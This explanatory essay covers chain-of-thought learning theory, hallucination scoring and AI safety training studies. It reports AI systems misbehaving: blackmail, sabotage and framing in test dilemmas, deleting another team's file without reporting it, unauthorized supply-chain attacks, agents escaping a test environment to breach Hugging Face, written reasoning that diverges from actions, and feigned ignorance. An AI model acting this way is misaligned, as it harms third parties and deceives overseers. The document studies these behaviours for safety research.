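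*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) shows how gradient descent finds the right pairs when training a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind current language models. "Chain of thought" means that a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

At each step, their network takes a weighted average of all earlier values and applies a fixed function to it. The function maps 0 to $-1$ and both $+1$ and $-1$ to $+1$. If the two correct values share all the weight equally, the function returns their product. For example, $+1$ and $-1$ average to 0, which becomes $-1$.

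At the start of training, all earlier values have equal weight. The gradient then depends on averages of products, each multiplying a step's correct result by two earlier values. This product is always 1 for the right pair, but for a wrong pair it is $+1$ and $-1$ about equally often, so it averages about 0.003 over 100,000 examples. The update therefore raises the weights on the right two values far more than the rest. Kim and Suzuki proved that one large update is enough to learn any such parity of $d$-bit strings, given somewhat more than $d^2$ examples.

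In this proof, training supplies the correct results of earlier steps, a practice called teacher forcing. When the network is in use, it relies on its own earlier results, so one mistake can make every later step wrong. Wies and colleagues showed that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error chances of the individual steps. A parity with 32 secret positions takes 31 steps, so if each step is wrong 0.1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 3.1% of the time.

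Wies and colleagues also trained transformers the size of the standard version of the language model BERT on strings of 8 to 256 bits in which half the positions were secret. The network easily learned the 32-bit task with the intermediate results, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million training steps, compared with the 100,000 steps of a normal run.

Gaussian elimination solves a 32-bit parity almost instantly, and a computer could even try all 601 million possible sets of positions. The failed run therefore shows a weakness of gradient descent on this kind of data. Someone who saw only the training curve could easily have mistaken the failure for evidence of a computational gap.

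Kim and Suzuki trained their small transformer on 100,000 strings of 64 bits, with up to 32 secret positions. They compared four training methods, all of which let the network compute its answer step by step. The results below are for 32 secret positions.

| What training used | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The final label only | No better than guessing |
| All intermediate results, with the network building on its own earlier steps | Early steps improved, but the final answer stayed no better than guessing and training became unstable |
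| All intermediate results, with correct earlier steps supplied | Solved |
| All intermediate results, with the network building on its own steps and a consistency check | Solved, one level of the calculation after another |

The consistency check ran the network on extra unlabeled strings. If one level of the calculation gave nearly the same output for all of them, it was not yet computing anything useful, so the check switched off the levels that depended on it. This stopped early errors from disrupting later steps. The second method also had intermediate labels, so those labels alone were not enough.

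There is also a theorem about training on the final label only, but it is weak for realistic amounts of data. With $d^{15}$ examples (about $10^{27}$ for 64-bit strings), it rules out success only within roughly $d$ updates, and only if the gradients contain small errors of the most misleading kind. The theorem therefore does not cover the failure with 100,000 examples, which is an experimental finding.

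### Who can supply the steps

Wies and colleagues extended their result from parity to every function that an efficient program can compute. Such a program is equivalent to a circuit of simple logical operations, and if the training data include the output of every operation, a neural network can learn the function efficiently. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, these functions include some that no efficient algorithm can learn from final labels alone.

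The pseudorandom functions behind the cryptographic learning tasks are an example. If one operation in the circuit combines an input bit with a bit of the secret key, its output reveals the key bit. The intermediate labels are therefore a trapdoor, and only someone who has the key can write them. The theorem shows that a person who knows how to compute something can teach a network to compute it, but it doesn't make the secret easier to discover.

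For many tasks, people do know the steps. Wies and colleagues cite an experiment by Nye and colleagues in which a language model added eight-digit numbers correctly about 35% of the time. After training on examples that included the intermediate calculations, it was right more than 99% of the time. But nobody can write out all the steps for the kind of question that debate is meant for, such as whether a research plan is safe.

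Some models produce useful steps without being shown them for each task. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before it answers, spelled out the word letter by letter and counted one D. For other questions, no feasible sequence of steps leads to the answer.

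### Allowing a model to say it does not know

Language models often state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues list several causes. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, appear too rarely in the training data. Some models are poorly suited to the task, such as counting letters. Some questions are computationally intractable.

Their example of an intractable question is "What is the decryption of $h$?", where $h$ is a message in a secure cipher and the model does not have the key. Suppose the training data consist of such questions with correct answers. If there are $M$ possible messages, the model gives a wrong decryption with probability at least

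$$1-\beta-\frac{2}{M-1}-\delta.$$

Here $\beta$ measures how well the model's probabilities distinguish correct decryptions from random ones, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The other quantity, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between how often the model gives answers that it rates above a certain probability and how often the training data contain those answers. If there are a million possible messages, $\beta=0.02$ and $\delta=0.01$, then at least 97% of the model's responses are wrong decryptions.

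The proof uses the model to test whether a decryption is correct. If the model gave correct decryptions much higher probability than wrong ones, anyone could use those probabilities to attack the cipher. So a model that cannot break the cipher must give most of its probability to outputs other than the correct decryption. If it also imitates data in which every question has an answer, those outputs are wrong answers.

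This bound does not constrain a model that always says "I don't know". The model gives that response with full confidence, but the response never occurs in the training data, so $\delta$ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues use the same idea to argue that hallucination is not inevitable. A system that answered only with a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and declined everything else, would never hallucinate.

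The computational gap therefore depends on how one states the property. Efficient training cannot produce a model that answers every question correctly if some questions require breaking a secure cipher. But a model that makes no false statements is easy to build because it does not have to solve any hard problem.

The restated property no longer requires answers, and the system that always declines satisfies it perfectly. To get a useful model, developers have to ask for answers whenever the model is confident enough. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and scoring it accordingly. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

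$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive exactly when $p$ is above $t$. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure expects to lose a point by answering, and one that is 95% sure expects to gain half a point.

Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. When a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Developers who train models to do well on such tests are training them to guess, so some hallucination comes from the scoring rather than from computational hardness.

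Changing the scoring would not solve the problem for the questions that concern safety researchers most. The scheme still accepts some false answers, since a model that is 91% sure should answer and will be wrong 9% of the time. More seriously, someone must know the correct answer to apply the penalty. A developer can only hope that a model that learned to decline on checkable questions will also decline on questions nobody can check. The model might also say "I don't know" when it does know, which is dishonest and hard to detect without an independent way to find out what the model knows.

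### Reasons and actions in safety training

For most of the behaviour developers want from language models, there is no list of correct intermediate steps, but developers can still choose between very different kinds of training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how much this choice matters.

The researchers tested models in three kinds of fictional dilemma, in which an AI system could blackmail someone, sabotage a competitor's research or frame a person for a crime. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%.

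They then regenerated the training responses with an added instruction that encouraged the model to think about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. The new responses showed the same good behaviour but also discussed the reasons for it. In another dataset, which was less like the test, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice.

| Training data | Size in tokens (words or parts of words) | Misbehaviour |
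|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, but more of them | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The quality of the advice was crucial. As the last step in preparing that dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%.

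The gains also differed in how well they carried over to other situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits covering a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best on the audits' overall measure of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on dilemmas resembling the test, almost never used blackmail. But in situations unlike its training data, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

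Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. A large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a smaller model, the constitution documents improved every measure in a short version of the audit, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

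A tenth as much data of another kind brought the rate to about 1%, so the smaller drop from 22% to 15% did not mean that good behaviour in these dilemmas was very hard to train. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice itself, so the better signal required only knowledge that already existed. These results show that ordinary training can achieve a low average rate in the three kinds of dilemma. They are much weaker evidence about rare failures elsewhere, and Kutasov and colleagues do not rule out that Claude would take harmful actions in situations that their tests miss.

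It is less clear why reasons help. They may narrow down the rule, much as the intermediate results narrow down a parity. A refusal to blackmail an engineer fits many rules, including "never threaten engineers" and "behave well when a situation looks like a test". An explanation that appeals to honesty and legitimate oversight fits fewer of them. Kutasov and colleagues favour the related view that earlier safety training had left gaps. Nearly all of it consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, such as access to email, whereas the dilemmas involved a model acting on its own. Adding descriptions of tools and more varied instructions to the training conversations made the misbehaviour fall faster, even though the model never needed the tools.

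Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on situations close to a test can lower the measured rate of misbehaviour without making the model much safer in general, and that the remaining misbehaviour is then harder to detect. This narrow generalisation could come from intractability, unvaried data or the implicit bias of gradient descent, so it does not imply a computational gap. The advice experiment shows that the choice of data accounts for at least some of the narrow generalisation.

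### Supervising what a model writes

A model can write one thing and do another, so supervising its written reasoning may not be a reliable way to supply intermediate labels. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out.

Kim and Suzuki's parity network computes its final answer from the intermediate results, and the labels for those results are correct, so training can improve the answer only by making the steps right. A language model's written reasoning, however, may leave out some of what determines its actions, so the model can avoid a penalty by changing the text and keeping the behaviour. The same caution applies to the explanations in Kutasov and colleagues' data. Their evidence that the training worked comes from what the models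 did in the dilemmas and audits, not from the quality of the reasons they gave.

### How often current models cheat

The security startup Gray Swan began publishing its own measurements of cheating in December 2026. One benchmark in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and reports how often each cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios use 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, a model had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

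The rates differ greatly. Those below come from the tracker and a Ukrainian news report about it, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
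| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's result shows that current methods can bring the average rate on these scenarios below 1%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it less likely that the developer trained on them directly. Two models from the same company differ by a factor of almost eight, so the high rates at the bottom of the table do not show that low rates are hard to reach in general. But the tracker has no information about what the developers did differently. The models with lower rates may have had better training signals, or they may cheat less because they can more often complete the task honestly.

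An average of 0.8% can hide a much higher rate in particular situations. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have exactly that average. Five repetitions of a variant would also usually miss a tendency to cheat once in a thousand runs. Even if 0.8% were the true rate everywhere, a model would cheat about eight times in 1,000 tasks.

The choice of scenarios matters too. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports on an earlier version of the model that came first in Gray Swan's ranking. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two older OpenAI models. To see what the model itself would attempt, AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. The two results don't conflict, because they concern different versions and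 different tasks, but a low rate on office-style tasks evidently cannot replace a test of hacking.

Measured rates can also be too low. In a separate study of cheating in its own evaluations, AISI used a language model to review what each system did. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the reviewer may have missed some cases.

A rate also doesn't measure how much harm each case does. InternetUA reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. That would count the same in a tally of runs as deleting a colleague's file. The Decoder also reports that AISI warned the consequences could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because more capable models could find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage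 when they work.
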